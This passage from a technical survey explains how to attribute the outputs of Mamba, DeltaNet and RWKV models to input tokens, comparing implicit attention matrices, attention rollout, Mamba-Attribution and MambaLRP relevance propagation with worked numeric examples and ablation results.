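where I is the identity matrix and each key has length 1. The matrix in brackets isn't diagonal, so it mixes the numbers in the state. One might therefore expect the contribution of token j to output i to need a whole matrix, but unrolling still gives a single number:

α_ij = β_j k_jᵀ (I − β_(j+1) k_(j+1) k_(j+1)ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_i k_i k_iᵀ) q_i.

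The brackets act only on the key side of the state and leave the value v_j untouched. What remains is a row vector times some matrices times a column vector, which is a scalar, and all coordinates of v_j share it. (The entry-by-entry formula in the paper omits β_j, although the matrix form beside it includes it.)

A two-token example shows how such weights differ from those of linear attention. Let β = 1 for both tokens, k_1 = (1, 0), k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and q_2 = (0, 1). Linear attention would give token 1 a weight of k_1 · q_2 = 0, but DeltaNet gives it −0.48. When token 2 arrives, its key retrieves 0.6 v_1 from the state, and the update stores v_2 − 0.6 v_1 under k_2. Since k_2 · q_2 = 0.8, the output is 0.8 v_2 − 0.48 v_1. If the two keys had been identical, token 2 would have erased token 1 completely. The decay in Mamba-2 can't erase tokens selectively, because it shrinks everything in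 a head's state by the same factor.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the matrix might be of interest for interpretability. They don't use it in training, because it requires a matrix inverse, and the computing time for that grows with the cube of the text's length. But a single row can be computed with the same backward shortcut as for Mamba. One starts with q_i and multiplies it by one more bracket for each earlier token. Each multiplication takes only a dot product and a subtraction.

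Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a decay a_t, so the entry gains the factor a_i ⋯ a_(j+1). RWKV-7, a later version of RWKV, has a transition that *FG²-GDN* (2026) describes as a diagonal decay plus a rank-1 correction, similar to the delta rule. *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2025) unrolls RWKV-7 into a weighted sum of earlier values, again with scalar weights, but uses the formula to motivate an image generator rather than to explain outputs.

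These formulas cover only the recurrence. DeltaNet also has a short convolution and a normalisation step, and Gated DeltaNet has an output gate, so a matrix for the full block would also need factors for these components.

### Recent work on RWKV-6 and hybrid models

Researchers have begun to compute such matrices outside the Mamba family. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026) does so for RWKV-6, which has a matrix state with a separate decay for each key coordinate and no denominator. The paper compares how strongly test markers in program code attend to the function under test in six transformers and one RWKV-6 model. At the RWKV-6 layer with the largest effect, the function received 6.4% of the attention from markers of Python tests, which sit next to it, and 2.2% of the attention from markers of Rust tests, which are in a separate block.

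To make the entries comparable with softmax weights, Jacopin set negative ones to zero and rescaled each row to sum to 1. This removes information, because a row of (0.9, −1.64, 2) would become (0.31, 0, 0.69), and the token with a strong negative weight would appear to have no influence. The derivation also computes each output from the state after the current token has been added. Yang and colleagues list a different readout for RWKV-6, which uses the previous state and gives the current token a separate weight. The difference changes the diagonal entries and one factor of decay in all the others.

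Jacopin also checked the result by preventing the markers from writing to the state at the same layer. The model's predictions shifted about twice as much for Python as for Rust. But both shifts were tiny, and the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.06), whereas the difference in attention was highly significant. The check matches the matrix on the direction of the effect but only weakly supports its size.

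Reading only the softmax tables of a hybrid model leaves out its recurrent layers. Qwen3.5, for instance, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax attention layer. The model never computes a table for the Gated DeltaNet layers, but the delta-rule formula gives one afterwards. *TokenGate* (2026), which presents a method for pruning prompts, treats these layers as having no attention weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measures how much attention goes to the first position, but defines this quantity only for softmax layers.

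Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that softmax tables alone can omit half of the explanation. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a small dictionary with entries such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. At the last position, one softmax layer put 83% of its attention on the right entry. They then ran a prompt that asked about a different key, took the output of the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before that softmax layer at the last position, and inserted it into the original run. The model answered the other question in 99 of 100 cases. The softmax table shows which entry the model read, but not that the recurrent layers had built the query that selected it.

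Computing matrices for the recurrent layers would only partly solve this. These matrices can show how the question's words reach the last position. But any product of matrices includes the softmax table as a set of fixed numbers, so it leaves out the words' role in determining that table.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by building no matrix. It runs the model twice, once on the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It then works backwards through every operation to divide the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Where two changing quantities multiply, both get credit. Suppose an output gate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 between the two runs and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, so the product rises by 1.6. The gate gets its change times the average value, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the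 value gets its change times the average gate, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. H would have assigned the whole product to the value.

The same principle applies to keys, queries and decays in Gated DeltaNet. Liang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B to compare DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, a method that traces importance back through long responses. When they deleted the highest-scored tokens first, DeltaTrace's ranking did better on 9 of 13 tasks. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, it ranked all the supporting facts near the top in 96% of cases, against 58% for FlashTrace. They didn't test implicit attention matrices on this model, so it isn't known how much of the advantage comes from crediting keys, queries and gates.

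## How are the matrices combined into one score per token?

A Mamba model produces thousands of implicit attention matrices for one input, but an attribution needs one number per token. Ali and colleagues adapted three procedures from work on transformers: raw attention, attention rollout and Mamba-Attribution. Wolf and colleagues later applied the same three to full-block matrices, which replace α in the formulas below.

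All three end by taking the token scores from a single row of the matrix. Vim adds a classification token to the image patches and computes the class logits from that token's final vector, so the scores come from its row. In a language model, they come from the last token's row. Vim scans the image in both directions, which gives each channel two matrices, so Ali and colleagues first add these together.

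### Raw attention

Let ᾱ_ℓ be the average of layer ℓ's matrices over all channels, L the number of layers and r the row to read. The raw attention score of token j is

s_j = (1/L) Σ_ℓ ᾱ_ℓ(r, j).

Ali and colleagues average the matrices over the layers because this gave the best results. In transformer papers, "raw attention" often means the matrix of the last attention layer alone.

The weakness of this score is that it treats position j in every layer as if it still held token j. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded the change in the predicted probability. In the first layer, attention weights ranked the tokens much as this test did, with a rank correlation of 0.69,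 but the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.20 in layers 2 to 5 and 0.29 in the last layer. By then every position held a mixture of tokens, and the weights had become almost uniform.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy was to follow the mixing back to the input. If a layer adds its attention output to its input, it computes roughly V + AV = (I + A)V, where I is the identity matrix and stands for the skip connection. Stacking layers then means multiplying these matrices. The Mamba version is

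ρ = (I + ᾱ_L) ⋯ (I + ᾱ_2)(I + ᾱ_1), with s_j = ρ(r, j).

Take two layers and three tokens, with these channel averages:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1, 1, 0.5 |

Adding the identity turns every 0.5 on the diagonal into 1.5. To explain the output at position 3, multiply row 3 of layer 2, now (0.1, 1, 1.5), by the whole of layer 1:

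- Token 1: 0.1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.25
- Token 2: 1 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.65
- Token 3: 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

Each product is one path through the network. Most of token 1's score comes from the path on which layer 1 copies it into position 2 (0.8) and layer 2 then reads position 2 (1). Raw attention leaves out this path because it only averages the third rows of the two layers' matrices. The resulting scores are (0.15, 0.55, 0.5), so token 1 gets about a quarter of token 2's score instead of three quarters.

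The order of multiplication affects the scores. With layer 1 on the left, token 1 would get 0.47 instead of 1.25. Ali and colleagues write the product with layer 1 first, which is correct only if layer 1 is nearest the output.

In Abnar and Zuidema's small transformer, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the removal test from 0.29 to 0.71. The evidence is much weaker for a more realistic model, a DistilBERT that classifies film reviews. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the weights with gradients instead and found correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

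Rollout also favours early tokens in models that read from left to right, because an early token has more paths to the output. In the example, token 1 has three paths, token 2 has two and token 3 has one. With 24 layers, they have 300, 24 and 1. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own models were not restricted to reading from left to right, recommend correcting for this before using rollout on a left-to-right transformer. The formula for Mamba contains no correction. Decay counteracts the bias by shrinking the weights of distant tokens, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

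A related problem arises in transformers, where the usual rescaling makes every row of a softmax rollout sum to 1. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, prove that if the rows overlap enough, the matrix is close to one whose rows are all identical, so the scores hardly depend on which output is being explained. In transformers trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. In a left-to-right transformer, the common row could only be (1, 0, 0, …), because the first token can attend only to itself. The theorem doesn't cover Mamba, whose rows have no fixed sum.

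### The skip connection has no natural weight

Softmax makes each row of a transformer's attention matrix sum to 1. Each row of the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, also sums to 1, so rollout gives the layer and its skip connection equal weight. The rows of Mamba's matrix α have no fixed sum, so the balance depends on the size of α's entries.

Multiplying the readout weights and direct term of every block by 10 and dividing the block's final projection by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes its matrices ten times as large. In the example, this changes the rollout scores from (1.25, 1.65, 2.25) to (98, 66, 36), which reverses the ranking of the tokens. A full-block matrix has the same problem because it also leaves out the final projection. The factor of 10 is artificial, but nothing in training fixes the scale at a value that would make the identity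 matrix the right one to add.

### Why rollout gives the same map for every class

The rollout formula uses only the identity matrix and the implicit attention matrices, which the model computes before the classification layer. It contains no logit, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same heatmap for "dog" as for "cat". Replacing the classification layer would not change the heatmap either.

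Rollout can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that tokens whose effects should cancel can both end up with high scores. Mamba's matrices contain negative entries, so a rollout score can be negative, but its sign doesn't show whether the token counts for or against the class. The score also leaves out the sign of the token's own value.

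### What the average over channels removes

Suppose a token's weight is +1 in one channel and −1 in another. The average is 0, so none of the three procedures detects any direct influence of the token in that layer. But if the token's values in the two channels are 3 and −3, it contributes 3 to each, and a later layer that adds the channels receives 6 from it.

The structure of the scan limits how often channels can cancel each other. Because the channels share B and C, each channel's diagonal entry at token i is C_i · B_i times a positive step size, so these entries all have the same sign and can't cancel. Off-diagonal entries can, because channels with different decays weight the N terms of the sum differently. In Mamba-2 the N terms decay together, so heads that share B and C have scan entries whose signs match at every position.

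The rest of the block removes this protection because its gates and convolution filters can be negative in one channel and positive in the next. Each full-block matrix is more accurate, but the matrices can cancel in a plain average even where the scan's matrices don't. Full-block matrices still gave better heatmaps in the tests on Vim-Small, so cancellation evidently didn't outweigh the gain in accuracy there.

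Even without cancellation, the average counts every channel equally, so a channel with no weight in the final projection is treated the same as one that determines the prediction.

### From transformer attribution to Mamba-Attribution

Chefer and colleagues brought the class back in by using gradients. For each attention head they compute two maps. One is ∇A, the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to each entry of the attention table. The other is R, the relevance that each entry receives from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit backward through the network. They multiply the two entry by entry (∘), set negative results to zero (written +), average over heads and add the identity:

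I + mean over heads of (∇A ∘ R)⁺.

They then multiply the layers' matrices together, as in rollout. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) simplified the method by replacing R with the attention matrix A.

In the simplified version, by the chain rule, the derivative with respect to entry (i, j) is the gradient at output i multiplied by the value vector of token j. The product ∇A ∘ A therefore includes the token's value, which attention weights alone omit. It estimates how much the token adds to the logit through that head.

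Mamba-Attribution also uses the matrices in place of R, because Ali and colleagues found that this gave better maps. But it changes the gradient and the order of the steps:

β_ℓ = I + (ḡ_ℓ ∘ ᾱ_ℓ)⁺, with the layers multiplied as in rollout.

Here ḡ_ℓ is the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to the block's output, averaged over channels. It has one number per position, while ᾱ_ℓ has one per pair of positions. The published formula doesn't specify how to match them, but the sensible reading is to multiply row i by the number for position i. In the last layer, only the classification token's output affects the logit, so multiplying columns instead would remove every patch from that layer's map.

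Continuing the example, suppose the gradients for class P are (1, 0.5, −1) at the three positions in layer 1. In layer 2, only position 3 affects the logit, with a gradient of 2. Suppose also that class Q has exactly the opposite gradients, as happens when its logit is the negative of P's. For class P, row 3 of layer 2 becomes (0.2, 2, 2) once the identity is added. In layer 1, rows 1 and 2 become (1.5, 0, 0) and (0.4, 1.25, 0). Row 3 turns negative, so only the identity's 1 is left. The final scores are:

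| Procedure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Rollout | 1.25 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| Mamba-Attribution, class P | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Mamba-Attribution, class Q | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The map now depends on the class. The gradient affects test scores less than one might expect, at least in transformers. When Chefer and colleagues replaced ∇A with A in their original method, the overlap with human outlines of the main object fell only from 61.95% to 59.88%. But this is a weak test of whether a map depends on the class, because a map that always highlights the main object will do well on it.

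### What Mamba-Attribution still leaves out

The derivative with respect to the block's output doesn't contain the token's value, so the method loses the advantage of the transformer version. As a result, the clipping step can discard tokens that raise the logit. For example, with a weight of −1, a value of −3 and a gradient of 1, the token raises the logit by 3, but the method computes 1 × (−1) = −1 and sets it to zero.

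Ali and colleagues chose this gradient to include the gate as well as the scan. In the formula as written, however, the derivative covers only what happens after the block's output. The gate acts before that point, so its factor is missing unless one uses the full-block matrix.

Averaging before multiplying loses more information. Suppose two channels have weights of +1 and −1 and gradients of +1 and −1. Multiplying within each channel gives 1 and 1, which average to 1. Averaging first gives 0 × 0 = 0. In general, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of gradients and weights across channels. Mamba-Attribution drops the covariance, which is large when later layers use the channels in different ways. Chefer and colleagues' 2021 transformer method multiplies and clips within each head before averaging.

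Both methods clip negative values, so no score can be negative. A word that counts against the chosen class gets a score at or near zero, which makes it look like a word the model ignored. Scores can be computed for the opposing class instead, but they form a second map on its own scale.

Clipping also requires more computation. Rollout can use the backward shortcut for single rows in every layer, so it never needs a full matrix. Mamba-Attribution has to check the sign of every entry of the averaged matrix, which has about 50 million entries per layer for 10,000 tokens.

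### Is attention an explanation at all?

All three procedures assume that attention weights help explain why a model produced its output. Jain and Wallace challenged this assumption in experiments on LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) with one attention layer on top. In one negative film review, the model put the highest weight on "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and barely changed the prediction. They argued that if both sets of weights fit the prediction equally well, neither shows which word was responsible.

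Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the attention weights in a trained model can't vary freely, because other parts of the network compute them. Jain and Wallace had cut that link and searched for new weights separately for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. To test whether the weights carry information outside the model that produced them, they used them in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.40 with uniform weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.75 with the LSTM's weights. With weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere, it scored 0.50.

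Their reply was partly a concession, because they were convinced by the evidence that attention correlates poorly with other importance measures. They also trained complete models that matched the originals' accuracy with quite different attention. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that researchers looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

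In the more recent *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that language models pay to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, possibly harmed a larger LLaMA and had mixed effects on a fourth model. They conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. This is only modest evidence against token attribution, because they changed all heads at once and confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, although they also measured the effects at much longer distances.

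### Which objections apply to Mamba

The argument from alternative weights is at least as strong for Mamba, because without softmax's restrictions even more rows produce the same output. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is also stronger, because Mamba has no separate attention module to detach. The step sizes also tie the weights in a row together, so the scan could never produce most of the alternative rows.

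The objection about mixing applies fully to raw attention. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention failed because each LSTM vector already contained information from the whole text. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for the LSTM but 0.65 for a simple model that processes each word separately. In Mamba, the mixing starts with the convolution in the first block. Rollout is meant to undo this mixing, but it tracks only the averaged weights.

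Their correlation test can't be applied directly to Mamba because it compares attention weights with the magnitudes of gradients. A Mamba weight of −2 could rank last by signed value and first by absolute value, so one has to decide what a negative weight means before running the test.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether a model needs its attention weights. On two news datasets, LSTMs with uniform weights did almost as well as those with learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little of the models' performance there. The nearest equivalent test for Mamba compares it with the older scan on selective copying. Input-dependent weights clearly matter for that task, but they may not matter for a film-review classifier. Ali and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both cite Jain and Wallace, but they evaluate their heatmaps by removing parts of the input and by comparing the heatmaps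 with human outlines. Neither group replaced the matrices to see whether the prediction changed.

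## How does relevance propagation work, and what must change for Mamba?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, starts with the logit and works back through the network one layer at a time, dividing the relevance of each output among the inputs that produced it. At the embeddings, it adds up the relevance of each token's coordinates to give one signed score per token. Because LRP builds no token-to-token map, it doesn't need to average channels or clip negative values. Adapting it to a new architecture mostly means finding suitable rules for layers that the original method didn't cover.

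### The rule for a linear layer

A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j. The basic rule gives each input a share of the output's relevance R_j in proportion to what it added to the sum:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j.

Without a bias, the shares of each output sum to 1, so the layer passes on as much relevance as it receives, a property called conservation. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) compare it to Kirchhoff's first law, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it. If every layer conserves relevance, the token scores add up to the logit.

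Suppose z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so that z = 4, and the next layer computes the logit as 5z = 20. All 20 units of relevance pass to z. x₁ contributed 6 to a sum of 4, so it gets 150% of the relevance, or 30. x₂ contributed −2, so it gets −50%, or −10.

An equal split would also conserve relevance, so conservation alone doesn't determine this rule. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, derive the proportional split from a first-order Taylor expansion around an input of zero. In effect, each input gets credit for the change in output when that input goes from zero to its actual value.

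The shares become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The usual remedy is to add a small number ε to z_j, with the same sign as z_j, so that the denominator can't reach zero. This loses some relevance. With z_j = 0.08 and ε = 0.01, for example, the shares add up to 89% instead of 100%.

### When LRP equals gradient times input

In a network with only linear layers, LRP and gradient times input give the same scores. To see why, write the relevance of each output as R_j = z_j g_j, where g_j is the derivative of the logit with respect to z_j. In the rule above, z_j then cancels and leaves

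R_i = x_i Σ_j w_ij g_j.

By the chain rule, the sum is the derivative of the logit with respect to x_i. In the example, the two derivatives are 15 and −10, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 30 and −10 again.

This still holds with ReLU, which either passes a value unchanged, with a slope of 1, or returns zero, with a slope of 0. Its slope times its input therefore always equals its output. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) states that the equivalence requires LRP to use the basic rule with no ε, and the network to have no nonlinearities other than ReLU and max pooling. The equivalence fails for other activations and for layers that multiply two computed quantities, and Mamba has both.

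Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat gradient times input as an LRP procedure, check whether each type of layer conserves relevance, and replace the propagation rule where it doesn't.

Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions predicts many of the failures from how a layer's output changes when all its inputs are multiplied by the same positive factor. If the output is multiplied by that factor, as in a linear layer without biases, gradient times input conserves relevance. If the output is multiplied by the square of the factor, as when a layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, the total relevance doubles. If the output doesn't change, as when a layer normalises its input, the total drops to zero.

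### The precursors: LSTM gates

An LSTM keeps a memory that it updates at every token, and it multiplies the signals entering, staying in and leaving this memory by gates between 0 and 1. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed giving all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass by determining how much of the signal got through. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) adopts the same rule and describes the gates as weights that change from one time step to the next.

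Other researchers divided the relevance between gate and signal, either equally or in proportion to their values. Arras, Osman and colleagues compared these rules on a task with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to compute a − b for two numbers a and b in a sequence. The correlation between a number's relevance and its value should then be 1 for a and −1 for b. When all relevance went to the signal, the average correlations were 0.985 and −0.993. With an equal split, they were 0.08 and −0.29.

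The same pattern appeared on film reviews, where they removed up to three words per sentence, most relevant first. They scaled the drop in accuracy so that a random order scores 0% and an order based on the directly measured effect of removing each word scores 100%. The signal-only rule scored 97%, gradient times input 66% and the equal split −3%.

But the signal-only rule can miss important events, as a small game in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* shows. A player collects coins, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. In an LSTM trained to predict the final reward, the moneybag opened the input gate for later coins. The signal-only rule assigned the moneybag no relevance, but rules that gave the gate a share of the relevance did detect it. A token that affects Mamba's scan only through the selection pathway has the same kind of influence as the moneybag.

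### The precursors: attention and normalisation

For transformers, Ali, Schnake and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. An attention head is then a linear layer from the value vectors to the output, so the basic rule applies. Like an LSTM's gates, queries and keys get no relevance.

The bigger failure was in LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Gradient times input gives

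Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) Σ_j R(y_j),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the layer from dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.001% of the relevance survives. The repair is to treat the divisor as a constant.

They tested both repairs by blanking out a text, restoring its tokens from most to least relevant, and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2's film-review sentences, gradient times input scored 0.847. Repairing attention alone raised this to 0.855, repairing LayerNorm alone to 0.907, and repairing both to 0.908. The LayerNorm repair therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement in transformers. Mamba has a similar normalisation step between blocks, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reuse this repair in MambaLRP.

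### SiLU

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then looked for failures specific to Mamba and found three. The simplest is the SiLU activation, y = x σ(x). Gradient times input gives

R(x) = R(y) + g σ′(x) x²,

where g is the derivative of the logit with respect to y. The last term is relevance that the activation creates or destroys.

Take g = 1. At x = 2, SiLU outputs 1.76, but its slope there is 1.09, so gradient times input gives 2.18, which is 24% too much. At x = −2 the output is −0.24 and gradient times input gives +0.18, so even the sign is wrong. The repair treats the logistic factor as a constant:

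y = x [σ(x)]_const.

The brackets mean that the model computes the value as usual, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The slope becomes σ(x), so the relevance at x = 2 is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, as it should be. In LRP terms, the activation passes its relevance back unchanged.

### The selective scan

The second failure is in the scan. At each step, the old state h_(t-1) feeds both the previous output y_(t-1) and the new state h_t, while the input x_t feeds h_t. Relevance should therefore balance between these two pairs, but gradient times input gives

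R(x_t) + R(h_(t-1)) = R(h_t) + R(y_(t-1)) + ε_t.

Here ε_t is the relevance that flows through the coefficients Ā_t, B̄_t and C_(t-1), because the layer computes them from its input. (For the proof, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues append the input to the state. This lets them treat C as a function of the state without changing what the scan computes.)

The leak can be larger than the output itself. In the earlier three-token example, the inputs were (2, 1, −1), the contributions 1.8, 0.36 and −2, and the output y_3 = 0.16. Suppose that token 2's step size is proportional to its value and that no other coefficient depends on the inputs. Gradient times input then gives token 2 the sum of three effects:

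- 0.36 for its content
- another 0.36 because a larger value increases its own input weight B̄_2
- −1.25 because a larger value makes the scan forget more of token 1

Its score is −0.53, and the three tokens' scores add up to −0.73 instead of 0.16.

MambaLRP treats all the coefficients as constants:

h_t = [Ā_t]_const h_(t-1) + [B̄_t]_const x_t

y_t = [C_t]_const h_t

The scan is now a linear layer, and the basic rule divides the relevance of each state between the old state and the new input in proportion to their contributions. In the example, y_3 has a relevance of 0.16, which passes to h_3. The old state contributes 1.08 to h_3 and token 3 contributes −1, for a total of 0.08. The old state therefore gets 0.16 × 1.08/0.08 = 2.16, and token 3 gets 0.16 × (−1)/0.08 = −2. The old state, h_2, is the sum of 1 from token 1 and 0.2 from token 2, so token 1 gets 2.16 × 1/1.2 = 1.8 and token 2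 gets 2.16 × 0.2/1.2 = 0.36. The three token scores add up to 0.16, the relevance of y_3.

All three coefficients need to be constant. If C_t still depended on the input, relevance would leak through the readout.

MambaLRP's repair restores conservation by assigning no relevance to a real effect, the one token 2 has on the output by erasing token 1. The −1.25 measured that effect. Kakati and Puhan instead divide the relevance of the scan's products among all their factors.

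### The gate

The third failure is in the gate, where the block multiplies the scan's output z_A by the activated second branch z_B. With the first two repairs in place, both factors are linear in the block's input, so their product is quadratic. By Euler's theorem, the relevance doubles:

R(z_A) + R(z_B) = 2 R(y).

Suppose z_A = 3, z_B = 2 and g = 1. The output is 6. The derivative with respect to z_A is 2, which gives a relevance of 2 × 3 = 6. The derivative with respect to z_B is 3, which gives a relevance of 3 × 2 = 6, so the total relevance is 12.

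This doubling can change the ranking of the tokens because it doesn't affect all paths equally. Every block has a residual connection that carries its input past the gate, so a path through ten gates would count 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too much compared with a path that used only residual connections.

MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant:

y = 0.5 z_A z_B + 0.5 [z_A z_B]_const.

Each factor now gets a relevance of 3. The LSTM rule would instead hold the gate z_B constant and give all 6 to the scan's output. This also conserves relevance, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer halving because it shrinks both parts of the gradient equally, which better preserves the gradient's direction than setting one part to zero, as holding the gate constant does. They left a third option, holding the scan's output constant, out of their comparison because it would cut off the branch that carries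 information between distant tokens.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026), which uses MambaLRP to compare image models with human gaze, incorrectly describes the method as giving the gate no relevance. Implementing that description would produce the alternative that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues rejected.

### The algorithm

These rules don't require a special backward pass. Libraries such as PyTorch have a detach function, which keeps a number's value but stops gradients from flowing through it. MambaLRP therefore takes three steps:

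1. Run the model with detach applied to the logistic factor in every SiLU, the coefficients of every scan, half of every gated product and the divisor in every normalisation layer. The model's output doesn't change.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to each token's embedding.
3. Multiply each coordinate of the gradient by the same coordinate of the embedding, and add up the products for each token.

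The gradient version takes one forward and one backward pass, however many tokens there are. It also avoids the divisions in the explicit rules. In the worked example, it only multiplies where the explicit rule divides by 0.08, so it needs no ε. However, the software needs memory to store the activations for the backward pass.

For the image model Vim-Small, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also changed the rule in the convolutions. When dividing an output's relevance, they give 25% more weight to contributions with the same sign as the output, which reduces noise. They chose where to apply this rule by comparing scores on the perturbation test. Using it only in the convolutions gave a ΔA_F of 4.715, compared with 4.684 for the basic rule everywhere and 4.196 when they also used it in the linear projections. The gain over the basic rule is tiny and may partly reflect picking the best of eight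 combinations. They saw no discernible improvement in the language models, so they kept the basic rule there.

Lee and Millan Arias try to avoid designing rules for each architecture. Their software, DynamicLRP, defines a rule for each basic operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, and applies it wherever the operation occurs. It covers 3,397 of the 3,421 operations in the computation graph of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. The other 24 are all the same type of operation, which splits an array into parts. But Lee and Millan Arias report no faithfulness test on Mamba. Covering every operation also doesn't show which rule is right, because MambaLRP treats multiplication in the scan differently from multiplication in the gate.

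### The link to implicit attention matrices

LRP and implicit attention matrices look like rival approaches, but inside the scan they use the same weights. With constant coefficients, the output of each channel is y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j, where α is the implicit attention matrix. Let g_i be the modified gradient at output i, meaning the derivative of the logit with respect to y_i after the detach operations. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to x_j is Σ_i g_i α_ij. The relevance that reaches token j through the scan is therefore

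R_j = Σ_i g_i α_ij x_j.

Summing this over all tokens gives Σ_i g_i y_i, the relevance that entered the scan from above, so relevance is conserved. In the three-token example, only the last output counts, with g_3 = 1, so the formula again gives 1.8, 0.36 and −2.

The backward pass obtains these scores without building α. Let s_t be the derivative of the logit with respect to the state h_t. Then

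s_t = C_t g_t + Ā_(t+1) s_(t+1), and R_t = s_t B̄_t x_t.

This is another scan, running from the last token to the first. It extends the backward shortcut for a single row of α to all outputs at once, and the computation still grows only linearly with the length of the text.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* derives a similar formula, in which the relevance of an earlier token is the product of forget gates, the token's value and a constant. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that what enters the LSTM's memory doesn't depend on the previous output. Mamba doesn't need this assumption, because its scan computes the coefficients and the new content from the current position's input, not from the state.

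### What the formula keeps and rollout discards

Rollout averages α over the channels and drops both g_i and x_j. MambaLRP multiplies α, g_i and x_j within each channel, then sums over the channels. A token whose weights cancel in rollout's average can therefore still get its full relevance in MambaLRP.

Relevance propagation also keeps the sign of each contribution, so a negative weight times a negative value counts as positive evidence, whereas Mamba-Attribution may clip it to zero. Since the gradient comes from the chosen logit, different classes get different scores. Subtracting one logit's scores from another's explains the difference between the two logits, because the modified backward pass is linear in its starting value.

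The formula also solves rollout's problem with the residual connection, whose weight relative to the block depended on the arbitrary scale of α. Rescaling a block to make α ten times as large without changing the model's function makes g a tenth as large, so the scores don't change. The residual connection and the block each get relevance according to what they added to the sum.

LRP does not provide a map from every token to every other token. Each backward pass explains one logit, so explaining a second output requires another pass.

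MambaLRP corresponds less exactly to the full-block matrix H. H assigns the entire gated output to the tokens that entered the scan, which is the same as holding the gate constant. MambaLRP sends half of the relevance to those tokens and the other half back through the gate to the output's own position. Comparing the two gate rules therefore also indirectly tests how H treats the gate.

### Which rules matter

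Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the three Mamba-specific rules one at a time and measured faithfulness with ΔA_F, for a film-review classifier trained on SST-2 and for Vim-Small on ImageNet photographs. They also compared the two rules for the gate:

| Version of MambaLRP | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
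| Gate held constant instead of halved | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the scan rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

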